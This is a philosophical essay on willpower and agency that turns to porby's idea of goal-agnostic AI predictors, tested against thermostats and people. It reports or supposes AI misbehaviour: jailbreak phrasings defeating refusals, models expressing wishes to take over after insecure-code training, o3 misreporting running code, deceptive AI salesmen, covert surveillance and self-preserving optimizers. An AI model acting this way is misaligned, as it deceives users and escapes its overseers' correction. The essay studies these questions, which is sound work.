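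Hornsby thinks it is a mistake to look for the agent among inner events, since any added motive is just another inner event. She imagines Jane, who receives a detailed account of nerve impulses that leaves out the organism they occur in. Jane could learn how an arm comes to rise without finding anyone who raises it. For Hornsby, the agent is the whole human being. A person raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that the arm goes up because she tries. Hornsby accepts that this account is circular and doesn't intend it as an analysis.

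Her account still leaves a role for controllers, because she grants that such capacities depend on people's causal complexity. Controllers could be part of what enables Nora to move her arm without any of them being Nora. Her account also suggests a rough way to distinguish arm movements from pupil movements. If a doctor asks Nora to raise her arm, she can just do it, but to shrink her pupils she has to do something else, such as look at the window.

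By that test, eating the soup would also have been a volition. Whether an act is voluntary seems to be a separate question from whether the desire behind it is one's own, and Ilio's claim only has to account for the first.

### The strongest force and the constitution

Christine Korsgaard objects to a picture of the mind in which reason and appetite compete and the person does whatever the stronger one favours. In that picture, Nora refuses the soup because her resolve happened to be stronger than her hunger. Korsgaard argues that this doesn't explain why the refusal should count as Nora's own, since the hunger is also hers.

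She prefers Plato's comparison of a person to a city with a constitution. A city acts when its citizens reach a decision by the proper procedure. If a mob burns down the customs house, the city hasn't acted, however large the mob is. In the same way, hunger gives Nora something to consider, and she decides by a principle she accepts. The decision belongs to her as a whole, hunger included. If she had grabbed the bowl despite her decision, that would have been more like the mob's act than the city's.

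Most of the arrangements for settling conflicts between controllers fit the fighting picture, in which strength decides the outcome. In Ann and Raj's office, each unit's influence depends on its gain, and in the model of the woman on the terrace, the stronger signal can shut out the other. Wentworth's committee is closer to a constitution, since a member's veto counts in full however mild the objection. An engineer could also build a selector with a fixed rule that hunger never wins during a strike, however large the hunger controller's error.

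Korsgaard could reply that obeying a rule isn't the same as accepting it. Disconnecting a heating unit with a relay doesn't involve any acceptance by the unit, and a selector that prevails because of its strong connections is only stronger than its rivals. Nora can also ask whether her principle is the right one. A controller can miss its set point, but it has no standard by which the set point itself could be wrong. A higher controller might change the setting, but the same would be true of that controller's set point. Perhaps human acceptance consists of enough controllers in the right arrangement, but nobody has described the arrangement.

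### Inherited urges and desires of one's own

Many people would say that Nora's hunger comes from inherited drives and her loyalty from reason, or from her real self. *Willpower, Human and Machine* similarly suggests that "I" might be the planning part of the mind. If that were right, the learned parts of the brain would contain people's own desires, and the innate parts would produce the urges that intrude on them.

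Steven Byrnes argues against this using the example of Nora, a hunger striker. Someone could ask her why she cares about freedom and not about ironing banknotes. Any reason she gave would invite the same question, until she reached something that just felt good or bad. Byrnes thinks this feeling must ultimately come from an innate drive. If so, her hunger and her loyalty both start in the steering subsystem. He adds that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that underlie parenting and sociability as well as aggression. He also draws a comparison with MuZero, a game-playing program that would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

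He also tries to explain why the two desires feel so different. To bind herself in advance, Nora has to think about herself, which people closely associate with how they look to others. This brings in pride and other social feelings, so her loyalty benefits from foresight in a way that her hunger doesn't. Out of loyalty, she might ask another prisoner to take away her biscuits, but it would be strange if hunger led her to arrange on Monday for somebody to tempt her with soup on Thursday.

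Watson gives the example of a man whose upbringing taught him that divorce is always wrong, and who may still recoil from it when he can see no reason to stay married. He learned the aversion, but it is as independent of his judgement as hunger is. A mother's tenderness toward her baby probably has strong innate roots, but she is unlikely to regard it as an intrusion. Byrnes therefore seems to be right that the two distinctions don't match.

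His regress argument is less convincing. Even if some things must feel good without a further reason, they might have come to feel good through learning, as the bakery's smell did for the man who used to get a bun after school. Byrnes also suggests treating the sense of ownership as a kind of perceptual illusion. That would be fair if Nora were reporting which part of her brain produced the desire. But if she means that she stands by the refusal and is willing to defend it, she can be right whichever drive produced it.

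### Finding a purpose in past behaviour

Innate drives alone don't explain how Nora came to care about this particular cause. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests that people get many of their values by interpreting what they have already done. A person in effect asks what she would have been aiming at if she had been a coherent agent, then adopts the answer as a goal. Perhaps Nora first sent back a meal because she was angry with a guard. The other prisoners took it for a protest, she began to see it that way too, and by the following week protesting had become her goal.

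Something similar could supply set points for the higher levels of a hierarchy. An observer of Ann and Raj's office might infer that the two units had a joint target of 21 °C. If someone installed a device that inferred this target from the temperature records and kept the office at 21 °C on its own, the office would have a set point that neither Ann nor Raj had chosen.

But the electricity bill would support the conclusion that the units were trying to use as much power as possible. Benson-Tilsen recognises the problem and quotes Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". One of his examples is the fear of snakes. Babies pay special attention to snakes without clearly being afraid of them, and might later decide that snakes must matter because they are dangerous. He asks why they wouldn't decide instead that snakes are good to eat, or that human faces, which also fascinate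 them, are a threat.

Some psychological findings fit the hypothesis. People who have agreed to put a small sign in their front yard are much more willing to accept a big, ugly one with a similar message. But a good deed can also have the opposite effect and leave someone feeling entitled to a lapse. Benson-Tilsen doubts whether the idea is precise enough to count as a hypothesis, but he distinguishes it from keeping up appearances. If Nora has adopted the goal, she should refuse a biscuit even in private, whereas if she only wanted to look committed, she would be more likely to eat it when nobody could see her. She would probably also refuse it in private if she had arrived at the goal by careful moral reasoning, so her refusal wouldn't show where the goal came from.

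### What happens in the brain before a movement

Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment is probably the best-known attempt to time a voluntary act. He asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it while they watched a spot circling a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement. On average, it began before the reported moment. Libet concluded that the brain starts such acts unconsciously, although he thought people could still veto them.

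Libet's participants had to time their own awareness against a moving spot, which is hard to do. Libet also treated an urge, an intention and a decision as more or less the same thing. The man with the tickle in his throat had the urge to cough long before he willed the cough, so an experiment that timed the urge would have placed his volition too early. In Bratman's sense, Libet's participants had already formed the relevant intention when they agreed to the instructions, and they only had to pick a moment to act.

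In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that chance mostly picks it. In their model, a level of brain activity, x, changes a little at each step:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + random noise

I is a weak, constant push toward moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The constant k determines how quickly activity leaks away, and Δt is the length of the step. A movement starts when x reaches a threshold, say 0.3. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, then without noise x settles at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the person never moves. Noise makes x wander around 0.2 until it happens to reach 0.3.

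Researchers usually detect the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Under this model, the average has to rise toward the threshold, because it includes only stretches of activity that ended there. The start of the rise therefore doesn't show that the person had decided to move. Similarly, film of the last few seconds before drunk men stumbled off a kerb would show, on average, a drift toward the road, even though the men hadn't decided to step off when the drift began.

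Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by sometimes interrupting people with a sound that told them to move at once. If activity happened to be near the threshold when the sound came, they should respond faster. The fastest responses did follow activity that resembled a readiness potential, although nobody could have known when the sound would come.

The model is not a controller, although I − kx can be rewritten as k(I/k − x), which is a gain multiplied by an error. The leak has no sensor and compares nothing, so I/k, which is 0.2 here, is only the value where the activity settles, like the weight of the man who always eats 2,100 kilocalories. A controller also acts to bring a quantity back, whereas the model produces a movement when noise carries the activity far enough from 0.2.

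Libet's subjects flexed a hand for no reason, which is an odd example of the will. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected how much money each charity received, and in others both received the same amount either way. A readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices and was largely absent before the ones that mattered. They suggested that noise has much more influence on arbitrary choices. If so, Libet's result may not extend to the decisions that people care about most.

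Later work complicates this. In 2021 Eoin Travers and Patrick Haggard had people accept or reject gambles, and looked for a signal like the readiness potential. The signal was no larger when the evidence was weak than when it was strong, but it was larger before pure guesses than before choices based on conflicting evidence. They concluded that it reflects an act's internal origin, not uncertainty about what to do. In 2024 a group that included Schurger and Maoz simulated networks of neurons in which slow build-ups arose from random fluctuations among competing clusters of cells. If the simulation is right, neurons that build up together should fire in a correlated way beforehand, and recordings from single neurons in people showed this pattern. This makes the accumulator more biologically plausible, and the competition between clusters resembles the one between eating and escape on the terrace.

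None of these researchers checked whether people were holding anything steady. A study of that would have to disturb the suspected quantity, as Powers did with his bars of light. For example, an experimenter could tell a participant in the charity task that a donor had just given a large sum to her favourite. If she is controlling how much that charity receives, she should now be more willing to choose the other one. (She might also do so because she thinks the money would do more good there.)

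Nora's refusal is more like the choices that affected the charities than like flexing a hand at random. Noise in her brain may help explain why she pushes the bowl away at one moment and not a second later, but it is much less likely to explain why she doesn't pick up the spoon.

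## What goal agnosticism means

Nora wants her friend released whether a guard brings her soup, a newspaper or nothing at all. The definition of goal agnosticism in porby's *FAQ* mostly concerns wants of this kind, which hold whatever comes in. It has two conditions:

- A random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimizer.
- Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about external world states. The best description of it is an agent whose utility function rewards only the way it turns inputs into outputs.

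Porby uses "negligible" very strictly, to mean something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that a computer can easily calculate from the text but that nobody knows how to reverse. A chance of 0.1% would be far too high, because a system that ran a million times a day would then produce a thousand dangerous optimizers a day.

The content of the sample also matters. A story about a man wondering what to have for lunch is harmless. If the system somehow ran a real human mind that was wondering about lunch, porby would see serious ethical problems but no runaway optimizer. A brilliant scientist bent on destroying the world would count as one.

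### A utility function that ignores the world

The utility function in the second condition gives a number to each pair of input and output, U(x, y), rather than to each state of the world, U(w), as an ordinary utility function does.

Suppose a weather forecaster's records justify a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Her employer pays her according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. If the true chance of rain is p and she announces q, her expected score is

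p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

When p is 0.7, her best announcement is 70%, for an expected score of −0.61. But she could hire a plane to seed the clouds. If that raised the chance of rain to 99%, she could announce 99% and expect a score of −0.06. Because her score depends on the weather, she has a reason to interfere with it, and so to want money for the plane.

A machine might have a utility function that gives 1 for answering "70%" to those records and 0 for any other answer. That answer alone gives it the highest possible utility, so it would gain nothing by seeding the clouds, acquiring money or faster computers, or ensuring its own survival.

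Porby calls a system like this an *ideal predictor*. *One path to coherence*, an earlier post by porby, describes it as indifferent to world states. Its utility function covers only its own outputs, given its inputs, so it can predict a story in which someone gets rich as readily as one in which he goes bankrupt.

Such a system would also have no reason to hide its inner workings from researchers. Porby adds a condition: nobody trains the model directly on what researchers find inside it, for example by rewarding it when a probe classifies its statements as truthful. If that holds, tools for inspecting a model might keep working even when it becomes very capable.

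### A switch with two settings

Porby's first example is deliberately bad. It involves two bots: InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to produce whatever output leads to the worst outcome. Both are in a box with a switch that runs InertBot when it points left and DevilBot when it points right.

No preference about the world holds at both settings, so the box as a whole meets the second condition. It fails the first because anyone who set the switch by tossing a coin would get DevilBot half the time, and DevilBot probably wouldn't let them switch it back.

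In a language model, the input text acts as the switch. Porby suggests imagining 10^500 positions, only one of which gives DevilBot. The numbers are illustrative, but if they were right, 10^30 blind tries would have only about a 10^−470 chance of finding that position. Text about DevilBot wouldn't count, since the output has to behave as DevilBot.

Porby thinks that a perfectly benevolent AngelBot would be about as rare as DevilBot in random samples. Users get helpful answers anyway because their prompts narrow down the possibilities, and a malicious user could write prompts that narrow them down to harmful ones. The definition doesn't limit how easy that may be. Porby accepts that a system could meet the definition and still be extremely fragile and dangerous to use, but sees no reason why anyone would build one.

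A system can also meet the first condition without the second. The household robot that always wants a clear hallway has an unconditional preference but may be too weak to endanger anyone.

### The predictor and the character

Conditioning a predictor means giving it an input that narrows its behaviour. Given the start of a conversation with a rude shopkeeper, a language model continues with what he would probably say next. The shopkeeper wants the customer to leave, but the process that works out his likely words doesn't need to have that goal.

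Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same distinction in *The Persona Selection Model*. They compare a language model to an author whose characters include the assistant that users talk to. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the assistant, but are more wary of attributing them to the model.

In principle, chess could distinguish a predictor from a model with the goal of winning. After a record full of a beginner's blunders, the model with the goal of winning would still play strong moves, while the predictor should continue with more blunders, because such games usually go that way. Even when the model plays well, porby thinks the character is probably more like an odd machine for reproducing the record of a chess game than like someone who deeply values winning.

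Porby rejects the objection that only results matter, because two systems that get the same result on one task may behave differently otherwise. A predictor conditioned to play superhuman chess will beat people, and so will a program with unlimited computing power that searches for whatever actions make it least likely to lose. But the two are guaranteed to match only on this task. The program might prevent its opponent from ever finishing a game, since that could be the surest way to avoid losing, while the predictor would do so only if its input led it to.

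This doesn't make every character safe. Porby agrees that if someone conditions a strong predictor to act out only catastrophic plans, there will be a catastrophe. Whether a system is goal-agnostic also depends on what counts as part of it. A model may be goal-agnostic by itself but not when a fixed prompt is counted as part of the system. The training process isn't goal-agnostic either, in porby's view, because it pushes the model, which is outside the process, toward a particular state.

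### How training could make preferences conditional

So far the ideal predictor is only a definition, and a real model might not match it. Porby argues that it would come close. The argument begins with a model that learns to predict two players, one playing ordinary chess and the other playing antichess, in which each side tries to lose its pieces.

Suppose that when a queen is under attack, the ordinary player saves it 95% of the time and the antichess player only 5% of the time. Training measures the model's *loss*, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move actually played, and then adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. If each player accounts for half the games, the average losses are as follows.

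| Model's prediction that the player saves the queen | Loss in chess | Loss in antichess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in both games | 0.20 | 2.85 | 1.52 |
| 50% in both games | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% in chess, 5% in antichess | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A model with a fixed bias toward predicting moves that save the queen predicts ordinary chess well and antichess terribly. A compromise between the two games helps, but the model does best when its predictions depend on which game is being played. Whenever the bias affects its predictions in antichess, the loss rises and training weakens that effect.

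Porby then widens the training data to include more games, players of every strength, everything people have written, computer programs and records of physical experiments. For a preference to affect all the model's predictions without raising the loss, all these sources would have to share it, and more varied sources share fewer preferences. The argument doesn't work for a single source, such as one person, because it relies on differences between sources. If a model trained on data from all of humanity kept a few moderate values that everyone endorses, porby wouldn't call it strictly goal-agnostic but would be fairly comfortable with it.

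A model might also acquire the goal of making good predictions, like the forecaster with her plane. For example, it could choose a word that makes the following words easier to guess. Ordinary training never rewards this, because the text already exists. A biased guess raises the loss on one word and can't make the rest easier to predict. But if developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for all its correct predictions over a long episode, steering the text toward something predictable would earn reward.

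The chess argument shows that training tends to remove preferences that spoil predictions, but it doesn't cover a preference that makes no difference during training and shows up only later. Porby answers that a model would have to acquire the goal and the ability to hide it at almost the same time, because training would remove any early version that hid the goal poorly. In situations very unlike its training data, porby expects a model to produce either noise or characters with no common aim.

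That seems plausible, but it isn't a proof, and porby doesn't claim to have one. Part of porby's research is looking for systems that should be goal-agnostic but aren't, and porby says finding one would be "a huge update".

### Outweighed preferences

In the thread, Ilio described an AI that is curious about what people will freely choose, and feels nauseous if its actions could look like experiments on people or on its own code. The AI could act despite its nausea, so he didn't think the aversion was unconditional. Porby answered with the example of a person who picks garlic bread despite disliking bread.

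As a formula, the person's utility is

U = 1000g + 100c − b

where g, c and b are 1 if the food contains garlic, cheese or bread and 0 if it doesn't. To bring out the dislike, offer garlic bread or the same garlic without the bread. The person takes the garlic alone, because 1,000 beats 999.

If the dislike were conditional, the formula would be

U = 1000g + 100c − sb

where s is 1 only when the input calls for it, as when someone asks an actor to play a man who hates bread. The rest of the time s is 0, and garlic bread is worth exactly as much as garlic.

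Ilio's AI fits the first formula. Whenever nothing else was at stake, it would avoid experimenting on people, even if instructed to. Porby counts this as a preference about the world, and expects the AI's curiosity to affect its behaviour too, perhaps by leading it to set up discreet ways of watching people. Many people might be glad to have such an AI, but Porby's point was that an AI with kind preferences about the world is still not goal-agnostic.

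### Descriptions are cheap

The second condition depends on how people can describe a system, and descriptions are easy to come up with. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

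Shah concluded that a system can fit a utility function without being goal-directed. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, his argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between fitting a utility function and being goal-directed.

The same trick makes trouble for porby:

U(x, y) = 1 if y is what the system does when it receives x, and 0 otherwise

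This function rewards only the mapping from input to output, as the second condition requires. It fits a machine whose goal is to turn the planet into paperclips just as well as it fits a predictor.

A utility function can even represent circular preferences if it scores the choices themselves. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. No utility function over drinks can describe him, because tea would have to score higher than itself. But a function over choices can give him a point for choosing tea over coffee, another for coffee over cocoa, and another for cocoa over tea. *One path to coherence* points out that an agent that resolves its preferences this way can still lose resources. The man might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with.

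A system is at least weakly goal-agnostic if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. Porby accepts that describing a system as having conditional preferences does not show that it is goal-agnostic, since every system can be described that way.

But unconditional descriptions are nearly as easy to come up with as conditional ones. One could say that InertBot unconditionally prefers whatever the world is like when it does nothing, or that a predictor unconditionally prefers a world in which screens show exactly the words it puts on them. If such descriptions count, nothing is goal-agnostic.

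So a lot depends on the phrase "best described". Porby says in a footnote that the conditional utility function should be one of the simplest ways to describe the agent. This works well for extreme cases. "It makes as many paperclips as it can" is far shorter than a list of the paperclip machine's responses to every possible input. For a language model, "it continues the text in a likely way" is far shorter than a list of every screen that could be called its goal.

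It works less well for cases in between. Suppose an assistant refuses to help with poisons in 9,990 conversations out of 10,000, and helps in the other ten because users have found an odd phrasing that gets around the refusal. Strictly, those ten exceptions make its preference conditional. But the simplest description is probably that it is against helping poisoners and sometimes gets tricked, as people do. Porby seems drawn to both answers, saying that such tricks suggest the values of an assistant such as ChatGPT aren't truly unconditional, but also that the character holds across a wide range of situations.

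Simplicity also depends on who is giving the description. In chess, "it is trying to win" is a short description only if the person giving it doesn't have to explain the rules first. A system could also meet one half of the condition but not the other, if a conditional description is among the simplest and an unconditional one is just as simple.

The phrase probably isn't enough by itself, but the definition becomes more useful when porby connects it with behaviour. In the thread, porby said that the observable sign of a goal is *instrumental behaviour*, which means seeking things as a means to that goal. Suppose a model tried to get money and computing power while writing recipes, chess moves and love letters, with nothing in the input to suggest it. Describing the model with a long list of conditional rules would then miss an obvious pattern. If it did so only when playing a schemer, the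 conditional description would be the natural one. The assistant that refuses to help poisoners would still be a borderline case, but researchers would know what to look for.

### Whether it would last

Even if a model starts out goal-agnostic, people may have good reasons to change it. Porby grants that a system built to pursue a goal will do better at it than one that isn't, and that a little more independence often makes a system more useful. In *One path to coherence*, porby adds that systems that don't try to preserve themselves will tend to lose out to those that do. A developer can also put a goal-agnostic model inside a larger program that pursues some goal, and the combined system is then a different agent.

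Porby's main reply is that a strong optimizer with a badly chosen goal is useless as well as dangerous. Suppose a simulated two-legged figure earns 100 points only for reaching a distant line. It might learn to flop along like a fish, or to exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. It would be much more likely to learn to walk if it also earned points for moving like a person and making steady progress. A developer who wants it to walk will choose the more detailed reward even without considering safety.

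This is convincing when whoever sets the goal soon suffers from the mistake, but less so when other people suffer. For example, a firm whose AI salesman misled customers might be happy with the results for years.

Porby also worried about further training. In 2023, porby suspected that developers had trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 so firmly into the role of helpful assistant that some of the assistant's values no longer depended on the prompt, though not enough to cause problems. Porby saw more risk in heavy reinforcement learning with a distant reward, such as one given only at the end of a long task, because nobody would know what goals the model had picked up. Even so, porby expected such training to make models useless before it made them dangerous.

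That expectation now looks too optimistic, since developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning and use them as agents on long tasks, and the agents are useful. It is less clear whether these models are still predictors playing a character. Marks and colleagues cite some signs that they are. OpenAI's o3, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. They also describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in the character, and leave open whether a model might also have aims outside the character. In either case, narrow training can change what a model does by default, so evidence that a model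 was goal-agnostic before such training wouldn't show that the finished agent is.

### Misuse and carelessness

Goal agnosticism does nothing by itself to prevent misuse, as porby admits. The *FAQ* advises treating a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In a reply to a comment, porby put the overall chance of doom from AI at about 30% and attributed 75 to 80% of that, or roughly 23 percentage points, to misuse.

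The commenter thought it nearly impossible to keep such systems away from incompetent or evil people forever. Preventing misuse might take a powerful maximizer, which would bring back the problem that goal agnosticism was supposed to avoid. Porby agreed that preventing misuse would take a strong system, but expected one that people could still correct to be strong enough, and to arrive before dangerous maximizers were common. Another commenter doubted that anyone could make such a system safe if all its users were free to modify it. Porby agreed, and said that releasing one openly would, in the extreme case, give everyone a button to end the world.

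A third commenter imagined a very capable system that causes a vast, irreversible accident because it doesn't want anything, and so has no reason of its own to check for side effects. Porby classifies this as accidental misuse, since people would have failed to narrow the system down to a character that checks before doing anything drastic. Porby added that such a character would almost certainly not be goal-agnostic.

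## Are thermostats, pairs of thermostats and people goal-agnostic?

Porby's definition makes it possible to go through Ilio's argument one step at a time. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A thermostat is goal-agnostic.
2. Two thermostats fighting over a room are goal-agnostic too.
3. Human volitions come from a larger set of thermostats.
4. So people are goal-agnostic.

Step 3 looks doubtful for wants like the nurse's compassion. Even if it is true, the conclusion depends on what counts as part of a thermostat, because that choice can change whether the same device on the same wall is judged goal-agnostic.

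### With and without the dial

In the thread, porby described two systems. One is the thermostat alone, with its dial as an input. It brings the room to whatever temperature someone sets on the dial, whether 15 °C or 25 °C. Because it doesn't work toward the same temperature at every setting, porby supposed it was goal-agnostic. The other is a "thermostat with temperature set to 72", which is about 22 °C. The setting is part of this system, which leaves the sensor's reading as the only input. Whatever the reading, the system pushes the room toward 22 °C, so porby said it was not goal-agnostic.

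A critic could dispute either verdict. The *FAQ* doesn't count a machine as goal-agnostic if a user can swap its goal for any other, and a thermostat with a freely turning dial is a simple example of such a machine. At every setting it works to make the room match the dial, which looks like a preference about the world that doesn't depend on the input. This hardly matters in a weak device, but a very capable machine with the same preference might glue its dial at the room's current temperature to keep the two matched.

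The thermostat with a fixed setting has the opposite problem. Suppose Raj holds a candle under the sensor of a unit set to 22 °C. The unit will cool the office even if everyone in it is shivering, because it keeps only its own reading steady. The rule "multiply the gap between 22 and the reading by ten" describes the unit about as briefly as "it keeps the office at 22 °C", and the rule mentions only inputs and outputs. The unit also does nothing to guard its sensor or power supply, so it shows none of the instrumental behaviour that porby treats as the sign of a goal.

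Porby's verdict probably survives this, because in an office without candles, "it keeps the office at 22 °C" is a perfectly good description.

### Do such devices have purposes?

Long before anyone used the term "goal-agnostic", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to judge the purpose of machines by behaviour alone. They called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final position. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose.

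Their paper ties purpose closely to negative feedback, in which the remaining error guides what the object does next, though it doesn't mention thermostats. It also starts from the human will, as Ilio does. Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that a person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle movements. They note that some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, can't carry out this purpose. As the glass approaches the mouth, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way, so they suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this sort of feedback.

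The philosopher Richard Taylor thought their definitions were far too broad. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he noted that, by their definition, even a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), he also argued that a roulette wheel would become purposive if somebody weighted it, as would a clock if it happened to break down at midnight on 1 January.

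In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that an observer should be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying or guessing at the structure of whatever performs it. One of their examples, which appears in *The Things We Do*, is a car chasing a man. They saw no important difference between a car steered by a human driver and one steered by a mechanism.

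This helps with the car but not much with the clock. The car changes course when the man does, whereas the clock would have stopped at midnight regardless. The man running from the car has little reason to care what is steering it, but we need to know that to decide whose purpose the chase serves. Nahas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who objected that such theories treat "serving a purpose" as the same as carrying one out. The navy chooses a torpedo's target, and whoever turns the dial chooses a thermostat's setting.

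Nahas also describes an older difficulty, which the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry raised in 1918. Someone can hunt for a pin in a room with no pin in it. Her purpose can't be a relation between her and the pin, so it has to involve something about her.

Some ordinary physical objects also pass purely behavioural tests for goal-directedness, though nobody thinks they are goal-directed. Bedau's example, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, is a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. He considers several ways to exclude it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a goal-directed system to depend on independent variables. If this means at least two variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing. If it means that two independent forces must push the system back toward its goal, a steel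 pendulum above a magnet passes. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that together keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could have excluded the marble more simply, since they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it. But that condition doesn't exclude a clock's pendulum, which draws on the clock's own spring and returns to its regular swing after a nudge. Bedau thinks these attempts fail because they leave out value. The water in a mammal's blood matters to the mammal, whereas nothing is good or bad for a marble. If he is right, a thermostat is closer to the marble than to the mammal.

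John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, later argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a thermostat has beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, but thought that a general theory should cover the simplest cases, just as the number system includes zero and one. John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that can't tell them apart fails from the start.

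Daniel Dennett took a position between them in *True Believers* (1981). He thought that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent. A thermostat barely qualifies, and little ties its beliefs to rooms, since somebody could connect the same device to a boiler or a bath. If an engineer gave it more kinds of sensor and more ways to act, it would be harder to fool with a candle and would suit fewer surroundings, so it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about a room.

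Porby's definition resembles Dennett's view, because it depends on the best description of a system and not on what the system is like inside. Even if Searle is right that thermostats have no beliefs or desires, porby could still say that a thermostat with a fixed setting isn't goal-agnostic.

Dennett's comparison counts against Ilio. People are the furthest from the plain thermostat of all the systems in the argument. The nurse who would refuse a pill that falsely reassured her cares about her patient, and a false reading doesn't satisfy her. She seems to have a firmer preference about the outside world than the thermostat does.

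According to Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness*, having goals characterises control systems in general. On that view, step 1 would be false for any thermostat. Powers had joined in these arguments about inner purposes, and he conceded in 1978 that none of them had settled anything, which is partly why he turned to experiments.

### Joining thermostats together

Porby said that joining goal-agnostic systems doesn't guarantee a goal-agnostic whole, but doesn't rule one out either. A thermostat and a piece of tape show the first point. Tape has no preferences, and if porby is right, a thermostat with a dial that can turn freely doesn't prefer any particular temperature. But if someone tapes the dial at 22 °C, the two together keep the room at that temperature.

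It can go the other way as well. Suppose Ann's unit has a fixed set point r and a gain of k, and an electrician wires up a second unit with the same set point and gain but connects its output backwards. The temperature of the office is then

x = d + k(r − x) − k(r − x) = d

where d is the temperature with both units off. Ann's unit would regulate the office if it were alone, and the faulty one would drive the temperature away from r. Together they let the weather decide, so the pair has no preference about the temperature at all.

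Ilio's pair is different, because both thermostats work properly and only their settings differ. Ann and Raj's units, set to 18 °C and 24 °C, resist any cold snap or heatwave that would take the office outside that range. The pair prefers an office at 21 °C to one at 5 °C, whatever its sensors read.

So step 2 is false for two thermostats with fixed settings. If the dials are free inputs, the pair has no fixed target, but it is no easier to call goal-agnostic than a single thermostat with a free dial. Fighting between the thermostats can hide their settings from an observer, but it doesn't make their preferences conditional.

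Porby also said that if somebody gave a strong maximizer the goal of maximizing a goal-agnostic utility function, and it succeeded, the resulting system would count as goal-agnostic even though one of its parts was a maximizer. A collection of controllers in a brain might therefore be goal-agnostic in principle, but someone would have to show that the controllers are arranged in the right way, because knowing how many there are wouldn't be enough.

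### Who sets a person's dials?

Whether people are goal-agnostic depends largely on whether their set points are more like a dial that can be turned or one that is fixed in place. Porby's view that they are not goal-agnostic is easier to defend, because a single unconditional preference about the world is enough to make a person fail the definition, while Ilio has to explain away every apparent preference of that kind.

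The need for air is a good candidate. A swimmer trapped under a boat wants to breathe whether she has just been reading poetry or arguing with her brother. A trained diver can resist the urge for minutes but still has it, just as the dislike of bread in porby's example remains when another preference outweighs it.

Ilio could point out that the main trigger of the urge is carbon dioxide in the swimmer's blood, which isn't outside her. If the system is the whole person, then set points for blood gases, water and core temperature aren't preferences about *external* world states. They count as external only if the system is her brain and the rest of her body is part of the world. This is a fair point about the definition, but drawing the boundary at her skin doesn't make her goal-agnostic. She will break a window to get out of a sinking car, and people store food and lock their doors. This is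 the instrumental behaviour that porby looks for, and it involves much of the world outside the skin. A mother's wish for her children to be safe is itself about the outside world.

In the thread, Ilio used a thought experiment to question how fixed people's preferences are. He asked porby to imagine someone cloning porby a few billion times and changing each clone's environment and education until the results were satisfactory. He then asked which unconditional preferences would remain. The clones would speak different languages, follow different religions and disagree about which foods were disgusting. Some might be willing to starve for a cause, as Nora is.

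Porby replied that the clones would still be human, and that it doesn't matter whether their preferences arose conditionally. The conditionality has to be inside the agent being considered. If someone tries a billion positions of a thermostat's dial and then tapes it at the one she likes best, it is still a thermostat with a taped dial.

Ilio's best answer is probably to ask how long an input can last. A language model starts afresh with each prompt, whereas a person's inputs never stop. Almost nothing said to a person in one afternoon will change what she cares about most, but a soldier's daughter may become a pacifist over thirty years. If a whole childhood counts as the input, an adult is more like a character played by a predictor than like the predictor itself. The system to examine is then the child's capacity to become one person or another.

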